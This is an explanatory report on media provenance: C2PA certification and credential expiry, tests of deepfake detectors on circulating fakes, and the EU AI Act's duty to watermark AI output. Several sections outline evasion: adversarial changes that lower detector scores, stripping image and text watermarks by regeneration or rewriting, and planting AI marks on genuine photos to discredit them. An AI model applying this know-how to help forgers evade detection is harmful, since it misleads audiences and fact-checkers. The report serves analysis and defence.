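C2PA launched the conformance programme in June 2025 to certify generators, validators and certificate authorities. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA tells buyers that certification is an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly and meets a minimum level of security. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* makes the stronger claim that the programme ensures products "behave consistently and predictably".

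Golaszewski and colleagues describe a much weaker process, in which C2PA relies largely on companies' own reports of compliance and examines neither the source code nor how the product works. They also found no security requirements for validators. C2PA may have tightened the process since version 0.1, and its July guidance mentions published security requirements. But two certified validators gave opposite results for the same Nikon picture, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of consistency.

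The team recommends independent security audits. C2PA could also publish a set of test files, including forgeries and files with revoked certificates, and certify only validators that return the expected result for each one. Testing validators this way would take far less work than reviewing source code and would have caught the disagreement over the Nikon picture.

### Credentials that expire

The Arizona Secretary of State, whose office oversees elections, ran a pilot programme for signing images with Content Credentials. One of these images passed validation in January 2025 but failed in two widely used validators a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

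The team attributes such failures partly to expired certificates, which invalidate any manifest that lacks a timestamp. C2PA encourages signers to get a timestamp but does not require one. According to its security document, however, manifests can be validated "indefinitely", even after the certificate expires.

Many organisations have to keep records for longer than these credentials lasted. Golaszewski and colleagues cite US rules that require keeping election records for 22 months, certain financial records for 25 months and political advertisements for two years. Requiring a timestamp for anything meant for an archive would solve most of the problem. But the timestamp would need better protection than it has now, because anyone can make a genuine old photograph fail validation by deleting its timestamp.

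Expiry also undermines C2PA's deployment guidance, which advises the public to be cautious about content with missing or invalid credentials. Someone who followed this advice in 2026 would have distrusted the genuine image from Arizona.

### What C2PA changed

Golaszewski and colleagues report that Google and C2PA adopted some of their suggestions before the study was published. The first Pixel 10 software left important metadata, such as the camera settings, out of the signed claim, and Google later made improvements. C2PA made some changes in version 2.3, released around the start of 2026. In its announcement, C2PA (2026) promised "stronger security" through updated validation and tamper detection.

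The changes listed for version 2.3 are more modest. A manifest can now state which version of the specification its generator followed, and a program that validates an ingredient can record which trust list it used. Both additions address the team's complaint about missing information, but they are optional, and validators may ignore the version number. The revocation query also remained optional. C2PA extended exclusion ranges to another method of hashing files, although the team wanted fewer exclusions.

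Version 2.4 followed in April 2026 and, according to Golaszewski and colleagues, addressed none of their remaining concerns. It was still current in July, when C2PA issued its deployment guidance. C2PA does not mention the study in the guidance and does not appear to have published a reply elsewhere.

### Faults that better engineering cannot remove

C2PA could adopt most of the proposed repairs with existing techniques, though older cameras and validators would need updates. Even a fully repaired standard would depend on the signing device being trustworthy. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that someone who takes full control of an Android phone can make it sign pictures it never took. The attack worked even with Google's camera app, which has C2PA's highest security rating. Makers can make such attacks harder, for example by signing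 inside the image sensor, but they cannot rule them out. Revocation can help only after somebody discovers the forgery.

Better engineering also cannot stop a signer from lying. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes how a file's validly signed history can contradict its watermark. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest linking C2PA to fact-checking and reputation services. This would help people judge the signer, but their decision would then depend on evidence outside the cryptography.

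Finally, anyone can delete a manifest, and no signature can prevent that. C2PA's answer is to store a copy of the manifest online and find it again through a watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint here is computed from what the picture looks like, so unlike a hash it stays much the same after compression. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove or forge watermarks and that fingerprint matching is probabilistic. People can therefore recover a deleted manifest only through a method that, like a detector, makes errors, sometimes finding the wrong manifest or none.

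## Deepfake detectors tested on fakes in circulation

When a picture or video has no manifest, a detector may be the only automatic check available. Detectors have scored close to perfect on laboratory data sets for years. Since 2025, several teams have tested them on fakes that people were sharing, and the detectors did much worse.

### How a detector learns

A modern detector is usually a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers collect images, videos or recordings and label each one real or fake. During training, the network scores an item, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to bring the score closer to the label. After many thousands of rounds, the network can often separate real items from fakes, but its developers haven't specified which differences it should use.

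Ideally, a detector uses traces left by the process that made the fake. Many image generators first produce a small, compressed version of a picture and then enlarge it. Enlarging leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels, which show up most clearly in the frequency spectrum, a breakdown of the picture into coarse and fine detail. A face swap leaves different traces, because the software pastes a new face into a genuine picture. The colours may not quite match, the features may sit slightly out of place, and a faint boundary may remain around the face. In a video, the face or the lighting may also change subtly between frames.

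Forgers usually clean up a fake after making it. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a last stage of production in which software smooths the boundary of the altered area, corrects the colours and re-encodes the file. This hides the obvious traces but can add others, such as unusual compression patterns.

A detector trained on one kind of trace may miss another. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a detector made by their own company, BitMind, on images from 21 generators. Its AUC was at least 0.999 for 18 of them but only 0.856 for Hourglass, which works directly on full-size pixels and so skips the enlarging step that most of the others share. Miyachi and Uys suggest that the detector relied partly on traces of that step, although it did well on a few other generators that also skip it.

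The network may also learn a shortcut, a difference between the genuine and fake items in the training data that has nothing to do with forgery. If the genuine pictures are all JPEG files and the fakes are not, the network can score well just by recognising JPEG compression. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found this problem in published data sets. Developers normally test a detector on items held back from the same collection, which can't expose a shortcut because the shortcut works there too.

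### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of deepfake detectors on media in circulation. Most of the team worked at TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that ran a free detection service. Journalists and fact-checkers used the service from April 2024, and the general public from that September. The team kept what people submitted and added posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. About 61% of the images and 47% of the videos are fake.

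Seven people labelled the material. They searched for the original source, read fact-checkers' articles and looked for signs such as lips out of step with the voice. They dropped anything they could not classify as real or fake. Audio was harder to label, because a skilled impersonator can sound like a cloned voice. When they could not find the source of a recording, they labelled it fake only if something else about it was suspicious and at least two commercial detectors also scored it as fake. The audio labels therefore favour commercial detectors, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge.

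They ran three open-source detectors for each medium, along with 22 commercial ones. The table gives the AUC of the open-source detectors on the data sets their developers originally used and on the new collection.

| Medium | Open-source detectors, original test data | Same detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial detector, Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.79 |
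| Audio | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.56 | 0.90 |

The published summary gives average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The audio and image figures match the detailed results, but the detailed video results show a fall of about 41%. The percentages also understate the loss. Guessing scores 0.5, so a detector whose AUC falls by 50%, from 1.0 to 0.5, has lost all its ability to tell real from fake. Most of the nine detectors scored close to 0.5. One image detector flagged 99% of the genuine images as fake, and one audio detector flagged every recording as fake.

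The commercial detectors came from seven companies that worked with TrueMedia.org, including Hive, Reality Defender and Sensity AI. Contracts prevented the team from saying which company made which detector. The best detectors had an accuracy of 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images, although a supplementary table lists an image detector at 86%.

The open-source video detectors were 31% less accurate on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, probably because their designers assumed that a forger alters the whole video. Background music, which forgers commonly add, made the audio detectors miss many more fakes, even after retraining.

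People tended to submit items they could not judge for themselves, so the collection probably contains fewer obvious fakes than social media does. A detector might therefore do better on an ordinary feed than on this collection.

### The comparison with human analysts

Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best commercial detectors are still less accurate than human analysts, whose accuracy they estimate to be at least 90%. But they did not test any analysts. They inferred that 90% was achievable after the leader of the labelling team reviewed a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% of those for video, 7.9% for audio and 9% for images.

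Two people trained in the same method can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the labels are accurate. But most of the disagreements were about whether to mark an item "unknown". The reviewer and the first labeller chose opposite answers, one real and one fake, for only 2.1% of the videos and none of the images.

The labellers could also find evidence outside the file, such as the full speech that a clip came from or a news agency's copy of a photograph, while the detectors had only the file. The 90% is therefore an estimate of what people can establish by research, and doesn't show that they can see more in a picture than a detector can.

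### A simple detector, better tuned

One image detector in the study was a general-purpose vision network with one added layer that turned its output into a real-or-fake score. When Chandra and colleagues retrained it on 60% of their images and tested it on the rest, it labelled everything fake, so its 63% accuracy was about the share of fakes in the test.

Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, suspected poor tuning. They used the same split of the images but let training adjust every weight in the network rather than only the added layer. They also changed the learning rate, which sets how far each round of training shifts the weights. Theirs started low, shrank gradually and periodically jumped back up. Two of their three networks reached 81% accuracy, and the third, a smaller network with a 2015 design, reached 79%. Labelling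 every image fake would have scored 61%.

So the original study had understated what a free detector could do, and the gap between open-source and commercial products was partly due to training. Chandra and colleagues' own results had hinted at this, since their retrained video and audio detectors came close to the commercial ones. But reaching 81% required more than 1,100 labelled images from the same service and year as the test images, and nobody has such examples for next year's fakes.

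### What laboratory benchmarks reward

To investigate why the original scores had been so high, an audit in June 2026 measured how much of a benchmark a program could solve without learning anything specific to forgery. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) took large networks that had learned from unlabelled images, video or speech and had never been trained to detect fakes. They froze the weights so that the networks could not learn anything new. For each item, such a network produces a long list of numbers that describe the item's content. The team trained only a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

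On a video benchmark covering 31 generators, this simple method had an average AUC of 0.885 after training on fakes from only one generator. The best specialist detector had 0.898, and the simple method beat eight of the ten best specialists. On an image benchmark, its AUC was 0.797, against 0.830 for the best specialist. It also came close to the best systems on a standard test for fake speech.

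On the video benchmark, the AUC for individual generators ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. The generators easiest to detect were mostly those whose output was closer to the training fakes than to the genuine videos. A benchmark can therefore include dozens of generators, many of which test much the same thing.

Pagon and colleagues' results support their conclusion that high scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that a detector has learned to recognise forgery. Their claim that the benchmarks are unlikely to represent realistic threats is less certain, because general-purpose features may contain real traces of generation. Castaneda and colleagues' networks also started from general-purpose training, and they did well on fakes from social media. But they did worse when the team froze them instead of training them further, which suggests that detecting circulating fakes takes more than general-purpose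 features.

One of the auditors works at Adobe, which promotes the rival method, signed provenance. The audit used published networks and data sets, so people with no stake in either method can repeat it.

### Newer tests of products and social media clips

In July 2026 Deshmukh and colleagues, who list only university and college affiliations, published a test in which they named the companies. They gave the same 100 images to 36 detectors: five commercial services, 24 open-source detectors and seven general-purpose AI models that they simply asked for a verdict. They chose difficult images, of which 79 were fake. The fakes included face swaps on genuine selfies, stills from AI video generators and real photographs in which a phone's AI tool had changed one small area. Most of the 100 images were small, with 78 measuring at most 256 pixels on the longer side.

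The table shows eight of the detectors at a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Type | AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 0.979 | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 0.923 | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | Commercial | 0.900 | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 0.890 | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| DRCT | Open-source | 0.866 | 35% | 2 of 21 |
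| Claude Opus 4.8 | General AI model | 0.791 | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | Commercial | 0.702 | 25% | 0 of 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | General AI model | 0.470 | 90% | 21 of 21 |

Neural Defend did far better than any commercial image detector in the 2025 study, though on different images. The median open-source detector had an AUC of 0.57. TruthScan and Hive usually scored fakes higher than genuine images, but missed about two thirds of the fakes because those scored below the 0.5 threshold. A customer could catch more by lowering the threshold, but would need labelled examples to find the right one. Accuracy alone is misleading because most of the images were fake. GLM-5.2 flagged every genuine image as fake and still had an accuracy of 71%, while a program that always answered "fake" would have had 79%.

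The test is too small to show which product is best. Neural Defend wrongly flagged three of the 21 genuine images, which is consistent with an underlying false positive rate anywhere from about 3% to 36%. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each detector once and describe the collection as a stress test that cannot estimate accuracy in everyday use.

A much larger collection, DeepFake-MIX, covers video. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 5,000 clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms with fakes the team made using 26 methods, for a total of more than 50,000 clips. All eight detectors tested did worse on the social media clips than on laboratory data. LAA-Net fell the most, from 99% accuracy to 69%. Detectors retrained on DeepFake-MIX generally did well on the social media clips, as retrained detectors had on the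 2024 collection. The newest of the 26 methods date from 2025, so even this test leaves out the latest generators.

### Compression, resizing and retouching

A detector can miss a fake from a familiar generator if the file has changed since it was made. Platforms compress and shrink uploads, and users add captions and filters. A forger may make the same changes to evade detection, but they are so common that a detector has to handle them anyway.

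Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested six open-source detectors in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*. They made more than 500,000 face swaps with two popular programs, SimSwap and Inswapper. Three of the detectors were barely better than guessing, even on fakes that had not been altered after they were made. Both researchers work at Sumsub, an identity-verification company, but none of the detectors was a Sumsub product.

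The best of them on SimSwap fakes was SBI, which looks mainly for the traces left by blending one face into another picture. Its AUC changed as follows:

| Change to the fakes | SBI's AUC on SimSwap fakes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 0.855 |
| Enhancement by an AI tool that sharpens faces | 0.777 |
| Shrinking to at most 128 pixels | 0.386 |

Shrinking a picture merges neighbouring pixels, which erases a thin boundary around a face. An AUC of 0.386 is worse than guessing and means SBI usually rated the shrunken fakes as more genuine than the real photographs.

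The design has a weakness, because Pirogov and Artemev altered only the fakes. Compression raised another detector's AUC on the same fakes from 0.797 to 0.881. Pirogov and Artemev explain that this detector, MAT, treated compression itself as a sign of forgery. That shortcut would fail on a platform that compresses genuine photographs too. The study shows that detectors are sensitive to these changes, but its exact figures may not apply to ordinary uploads, where genuine and fake pictures go through the same processing.

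Yang and colleagues put watermarks, subtitles, stickers or scrolling comments over test videos, as users do, and the accuracy of the Xception detector fell from 99.4% to an average of 72.0%. They also retouched faces with tools like those in many phone apps. Heavy skin smoothing raised the share of genuine images that one detector classified as fake from 27.1% to 39.3%. Heavy brightening raised the share of fakes that it missed from 21.7% to 35.0%. A beauty filter can therefore cause a detector to classify a genuine picture as fake, as apparently happened with the Netanyahu video.

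### Deliberate evasion

An attacker can also alter a fake to lower its score, with changes too small for a viewer to notice. Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's detector on a public collection of images that other researchers had altered to fool seven different detectors. The AUC fell from 0.969 on unaltered images to 0.894, 0.821 and 0.695 as the permitted size of the changes grew.

These figures understate the practical loss. When the threshold was set so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images, it caught 71% of the unaltered fakes, 44% of those with the smallest changes and 11% of those with the largest.

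Nobody had designed these alterations to defeat BitMind's detector, so an attacker could cause these losses without ever having used it. An attacker who could submit images to it and see the scores would probably cause larger losses.

### Retraining a detector continuously

Miyachi and Uys blame most of these failures on the practice of training a detector once and then leaving it alone while generators improve. BitMind's answer is a permanent competition on Bittensor, an online network that pays participants for AI work. It runs as follows:

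1. Some participants generate images and videos in response to prompts. Others, called validators, check that each result fits its prompt and has the right C2PA metadata. The pool of test material changes about every four hours.
2. A third group submits detectors. The competition scores them on public data sets, a private set and the fresh fakes, and the best detector for each medium takes the whole reward for that round.
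3. People who generated fakes earn an extra reward later if their work fooled the current detectors, which gives them a reason to use the newest generators.
4. BitMind takes the winning design, trains it further and releases it as a dated snapshot, which stays the same until the next release.

The first step uses provenance to support detection. A detector needs correctly labelled fakes to learn from, and here signed metadata helps confirm that a generator made them.

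The 15 April 2026 snapshot had an AUC of 0.915 on Deepfake-Eval-2024's images and 0.822 on its videos, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the best commercial detectors in the original study. Miyachi and Uys call the image result a tie and the video result at most a marginal improvement. They have a commercial interest in the outcome, and they took their rivals' scores from earlier publications rather than testing the products themselves. But they also published some unflattering results and mention an independent audit that found their detector caught few fakes in practice.

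To measure the benefit of retraining, they tested three successive detector snapshots on the same media from recent generators, including the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

| Snapshot | AUC on images | AUC on videos |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The November snapshot had never trained on output from these generators, while the later ones had trained on other samples from them. The gains therefore show how quickly BitMind got better at detecting output from known generators, but not that newer snapshots are better at detecting output from unknown ones. The detector's design may also have changed between snapshots, so new training data may not explain the whole gain.

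In a second test, the April snapshot flagged 92% of the fake images and 80% of the fake videos that participants made in June and July. This is better evidence about new material, because none of it existed when BitMind trained the snapshot. But the test contained no genuine media, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Neither test included an adversary adapting to the April snapshot. The competition rewards people for fooling detectors, so it captures some of the contest between forgers and defenders. However, its participants hand over their fakes, follow prompts and pass a metadata check. A real forger chooses the subject, shows the fake to nobody before publishing it, and may keep testing it against the current snapshot until it passes. BitMind can train on that technique only after somebody has recognised the fake and labelled it, which may be too late if the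 forger only needed a video to be believed for one day before an election.

### From error rates to use

BitMind's measured error rates also allow an estimate of how many flags would be correct when fakes are rare. On the images of Deepfake-Eval-2024, the April snapshot caught 58% of the fakes when it wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine images. If a platform used it at that setting on 1,000,000 images, of which 1% were fake, it would flag 5,800 fakes and 9,900 genuine images, so about 37% of its flags would be correct. For video, the detector caught only 24% of the fakes at the same false positive rate, so with the same share of fakes, about 19% of its flags would be correct. In both cases, a platform that deleted everything flagged would remove more genuine items than fakes.

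The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checking desk, which receives items that people already suspect. About 61% of the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024 were fake. In 1,000 images with that share of fakes, the detector would flag about 355 fakes and 4 genuine images, so 99% of its flags would be correct. It would also miss 257 fakes, so about 40% of the images it did not flag would be fake. An analyst could therefore take a flag seriously but should not assume that an unflagged image is genuine.

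This suits triage, in which a detector sorts a queue and people make the decisions. Castaneda and colleagues' best network could pick out more than 30% of the fakes in its test without wrongly flagging any genuine image. The test had only about 300 genuine images, so the true false positive rate could be around 1%. Even so, a desk could use such a setting to put the most likely fakes first and spend most of its time on the rest. Speed is rarely an obstacle, since the commercial services tested by Deshmukh and colleagues took between 0.2 and 22 seconds per image.

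A high detector score on an unsigned video from an unknown account gives an analyst a reason to search for the original footage. Labellers at TrueMedia.org settled many of their cases through such searches.

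## The EU duty to mark AI output with metadata and watermarks

Detection is easier when the generator has put a known signal in its output. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required companies to do this since 2 August 2026. The duty combines provenance and detection, because the generator marks an item when making it and somebody else has to examine the item later to find the mark.

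### What Article 50 requires

The Act distinguishes providers, which put AI systems on the market, from deployers, which use them. Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that it can be detected as made or altered by AI. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The law firm Paul, Weiss lists three exceptions: systems that assist with standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter the user's input, and systems used to detect or prosecute crime.

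Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell their audience about deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. In an obviously artistic or satirical work, a notice in the credits can be enough. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A fake video of a minister therefore needs an invisible mark from the generator's provider and a visible label from whoever publishes it.

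The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, gave existing systems more time to comply. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The law firm COBALT notes that content already in circulation on 2 August needs no mark, so years of unmarked AI pictures will stay online. The transparency rules also apply to AI agents that generate content or interact with people, according to Commission guidance summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

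### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 names no technique, and the Act's introductory recitals only give examples, such as watermarks, metadata and fingerprints. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out which techniques providers should use. Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission has judged it adequate, so a company can demonstrate compliance by following it. A company that prefers its own methods must convince national authorities that they are good enough. By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission.

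For images, audio and video, the code specifies two layers of marking. The first is digitally signed, timestamped metadata that records whether AI made or altered the content. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says no other technology meets the description. The second layer is a watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no mark. Text inside a PDF or Word file needs both layers.

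Providers must also supply a detector, free of charge in most cases, that shows whether each result is based on the metadata or the watermark. For plain text, they may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because short or edited passages can give misleading results. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. Otherwise, a fact-checker would have to try each company's detector in turn. One permitted solution is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which company's detector to use.

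The marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning. But the code sets no numerical threshold, and providers may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two companies could therefore both report compliance even if one's watermarks are much weaker than the other's.

Ordinary deepfake detectors, which look for unintended traces, are optional. Bontcheva and colleagues judged them too immature to meet the Act's requirements, which is consistent with the results on fakes in circulation.

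### How an image watermark works

Meta's Pixel Seal is a published example. Like the image version of SynthID, Google's watermark, it adds the signal to a finished picture. Other schemes hide it while the generator is still forming the image. Pixel Seal's type of watermark works as follows:

1. The developers train two neural networks together. The encoder makes small changes to the pixels to hide a string of bits, and the decoder tries to read the string back. The training software usually compresses or crops the pictures in between, and it penalises both visible changes and misread bits.
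2. After the generator makes a picture, the encoder hides a 256-bit string in it.
3. Later, somebody runs the decoder on a copy of the picture and gets 256 bits, some of which may be wrong.
4. The detector counts how many bits match the expected string. If the share, called the bit accuracy, is above a threshold such as 0.75, it reports a watermark.

An unmarked picture matches about half of the watermark's 256 bits by luck. If each bit behaves like a separate coin toss, the chance that at least 192 match is far below one in a trillion. No deepfake detector comes near that false positive rate, because it relies on an estimate of what fakes look like, while a watermark detector compares the picture's bits with a known string.

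The length of the string affects how often an unmarked picture matches by luck. With 32 bits and the same threshold, about one in 286 would. But every extra bit has to share the same pixels, so the encoder must either change the picture more or make each bit easier to damage. The same problem arises if the watermark also carries a message, such as the model's version number. The detector has no expected values to compare those bits with, so it cannot use them in the same way to rule out a lucky match. A lower threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also produces more false positives.

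### How a text watermark works

A text watermark has to hide in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the one that the company puts in the output of Claude, its family of language models. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word, and normally a random number settles the choice. The watermark replaces that random number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. A much simplified scheme of this kind has four steps:

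1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software draws two candidates according to those probabilities, say "overcast" and "grey".
2. It uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate. To anyone without the key, these numbers look random.
3. It keeps the candidate with the higher number.
4. To check a text later, the detector recomputes the number for every word in it and takes the average.

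Ordinary text averages about 0.5. If the two candidates always differ, marked text averages about 0.67, the expected value of the higher of two random numbers. Over many different contexts, the two candidates win equally often, so every word keeps its usual probability.

The next table gives approximate detection rates for this simplified scheme, assuming that the two candidates differed at every word.

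| Words in the passage | False positive rate allowed | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1% | 75% |
| 100 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | one in a million | 90% |
| 100, half no longer matching the key | 1% | 73% |
| 100, half no longer matching the key | one in a million | 2% |

A school that checks thousands of honest essays needs a very low false positive rate, and at that setting moderate editing defeats the simplified detector. An editor can reach the last two rows by replacing fewer than half of the words. Each word's number depends on the words just before it, so each replacement also changes the numbers for the next few words.

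Real passages contain less signal than assumed in the table. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model will almost certainly choose "Mathematica", so both draws give the same word and the key doesn't affect the choice. Anthropic says that factual passages and computer code therefore have a sparser watermark than other text. A longer passage can compensate, which is why the code of practice exempts very short ones.

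### Removing and forging watermarks

Image watermarks can survive ordinary handling well. The March 2026 paper *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* includes a test of Pixel Seal on 500 generated images, each altered in three ways.

| Change to the image | Lowest bit accuracy among 500 images |
|---|---|
| None | 0.973 |
| JPEG compression at quality 80 | 0.973 |
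| Cropping by 10% and resizing | 0.902 |
| Imitation of a screenshot shared online | 0.906 |

All 1,500 altered images stayed far above the threshold of 0.75, and none of the 500 unmarked images scored near it.

Attackers who deliberately remove a watermark usually do it by regeneration, which means having a second AI model redraw the picture with almost the same content. The new picture looks right to a viewer but no longer contains the watermark's pattern. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites a 2024 competition in which the winning system stripped several kinds of watermark this way while keeping the pictures' quality high. It also cites a mathematical proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks, so better training of the encoder is unlikely to solve the problem for that class.

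Watermarks are easier to remove from text. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it. Soon after the company's announcement, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes the watermark from Claude's text, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

Attackers can also test their changes against a public watermark detector, as forgers can with a deepfake detector. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to limit how often someone may query a detector. A limit slows the attack, but an attacker with several accounts or a locally installed detector could get around it.

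A forger may instead want to put an AI watermark on a genuine photograph to discredit it. Researchers have transplanted watermarks from one image to another when attacking open-source schemes. An easier method, which requires no technical skill, may be to ask an AI tool that complies with the EU duty to make a trivial change to the photograph. The tool may then mark the whole picture. The mark would be accurate, since AI did process the file, but anyone who took it as proof of fabrication would be wrong. Someone could do the same to a person's essay by having Claude translate it, because Claude chooses every word of a translation.

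### Generators that the duty does not reach

The marking duty works through companies, but people can run some generators without a company's involvement. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own computer and change the software around it. This makes a built-in watermark easy to switch off. In the experiment on contradictions, the researchers switched off the one in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator with public weights, so that it would not interfere with their own.

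The code by Bontcheva and colleagues encourages developers to build the watermark into the model, so that a user cannot remove it by deleting a line of code. But a user who has the weights could still remove it by retraining the model. Signed metadata have a similar weakness, because a signing key stored on a user's computer is hard to keep secret. The code waives the requirement to protect the key where secure handling is impossible. It also requires most providers to prohibit the removal of metadata in their terms of use, but providers that use an open-source licence only have to advise users against it. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, had asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models after seeing the second draft.

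Companies can also decline to sign. The Commission's list of signatories includes several makers of open-weight models, among them Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, but not Midjourney, Stability AI, xAI or DeepSeek. The law still applies to non-signatories that serve the EU, and they may mark their output in other ways. But to enforce the law, an authority must identify the provider and have some power over it, which is difficult if the provider is anonymous or has no business in Europe. Before the duty began, one survey cited in the contradictions paper found adequate watermarks in only 38% of AI image generators.

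Suppose 90% of AI images eventually carry a readable mark. A missing mark would then be fairly good evidence that a randomly chosen image was not made by AI. It would be much weaker evidence about an image made to deceive, because its maker could choose a generator that doesn't add marks.

### Why the code asks for two layers

Signed metadata can include the generator's name, the time and a list of edits, all of which a validator can check exactly, but a screenshot removes it. A watermark survives the screenshot but usually shows little more than that a certain company's AI was involved. If one route across the internet strips the metadata from half of all files and the watermarks from 5%, and the two losses are independent, 2.5% of files lose both.

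Metadata and watermark losses are often not independent. Jia and colleagues warn that seemingly separate signals can fail together after regeneration. A forger who has an unmarked generator redraw a picture removes both the metadata and the watermark in one step. Using both therefore protects much better against careless platforms than against people determined to remove them.

Not every signatory seems to apply both layers to pictures. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarks for text and Content Credentials for files such as PNG and JPEG images, but no image watermark. A screenshot of a chart made by Claude would therefore be unmarked.

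### When the signature and the watermark disagree

An image's manifest and watermark can also contradict each other, because manifest validators don't look for watermarks and watermark detectors don't read manifests. In the March 2026 paper, researchers demonstrated this by signing copies of the same 500 watermarked images with two different manifests. The accurate manifest listed the action as "created", the source as an AI model and the software as Stable Diffusion XL. The misleading one listed the action as "edited" and the software as "PhotoEditor/2.0", and omitted the source. According to the paper, C2PA's specification does not require signers to declare that AI made a picture.

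They then uploaded an example of each to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site labelled the picture as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but as edited by a person, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. The only warning in either case was that the site did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had issued the certificate themselves. A forger with a certificate from a recognised authority would avoid that warning.

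Such a file could arise without bad intent. A designer might open a watermarked AI image in an editing program that does not check for watermarks, brighten it, and export it with a valid record that lists only the brightening.

The proposed cross-check runs both tests and compares the answers:

| Valid manifest? | AI watermark? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence of origin |
| No | Yes | Probably AI-made, history unknown |
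| Yes | No | Only the signed history to go on |
| Yes, declares AI | Yes | The two agree |
| Yes, does not declare AI | Yes | Contradiction |

The researchers tested the cross-check on 3,500 files, and it classified all of them correctly. Of these files, 500 had no marks, 500 had only a watermark, 500 had the honest manifest and 500 had the misleading manifest. The researchers added the misleading manifest to the other 1,500 after compressing them, cropping them or turning them into imitation screenshots.

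That perfect score is weak evidence of how well the check would work in practice. The check combines two tests that each worked almost flawlessly under these conditions, and the researchers controlled the watermark, the detector and the signing. They included no signed camera photographs, so they did not measure how often the check would cast doubt on a genuine one. Outside the laboratory, a newsroom would also need access to the detector of every company whose watermark might be present.

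The paper calls a contradictory file an "authenticated fake", which is too strong for some cases. A photographer may have used an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a genuine picture, or an enemy may have transplanted a watermark onto the picture. A contradiction is a good reason to ask the signer what happened. The lack of one is less informative, because a forger who removes the watermark before signing leaves a misleading manifest with nothing to contradict it. The researchers consider that case arguably more dangerous.

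One proposal is that C2PA could require editing software to check for a watermark before it signs a file. This would catch a designer's innocent omission while the designer can still correct it. The EU's code requires a detector to report which layer, such as the metadata or the watermark, a result came from, but has no rule for files whose layers conflict.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark and "made with AI" labels

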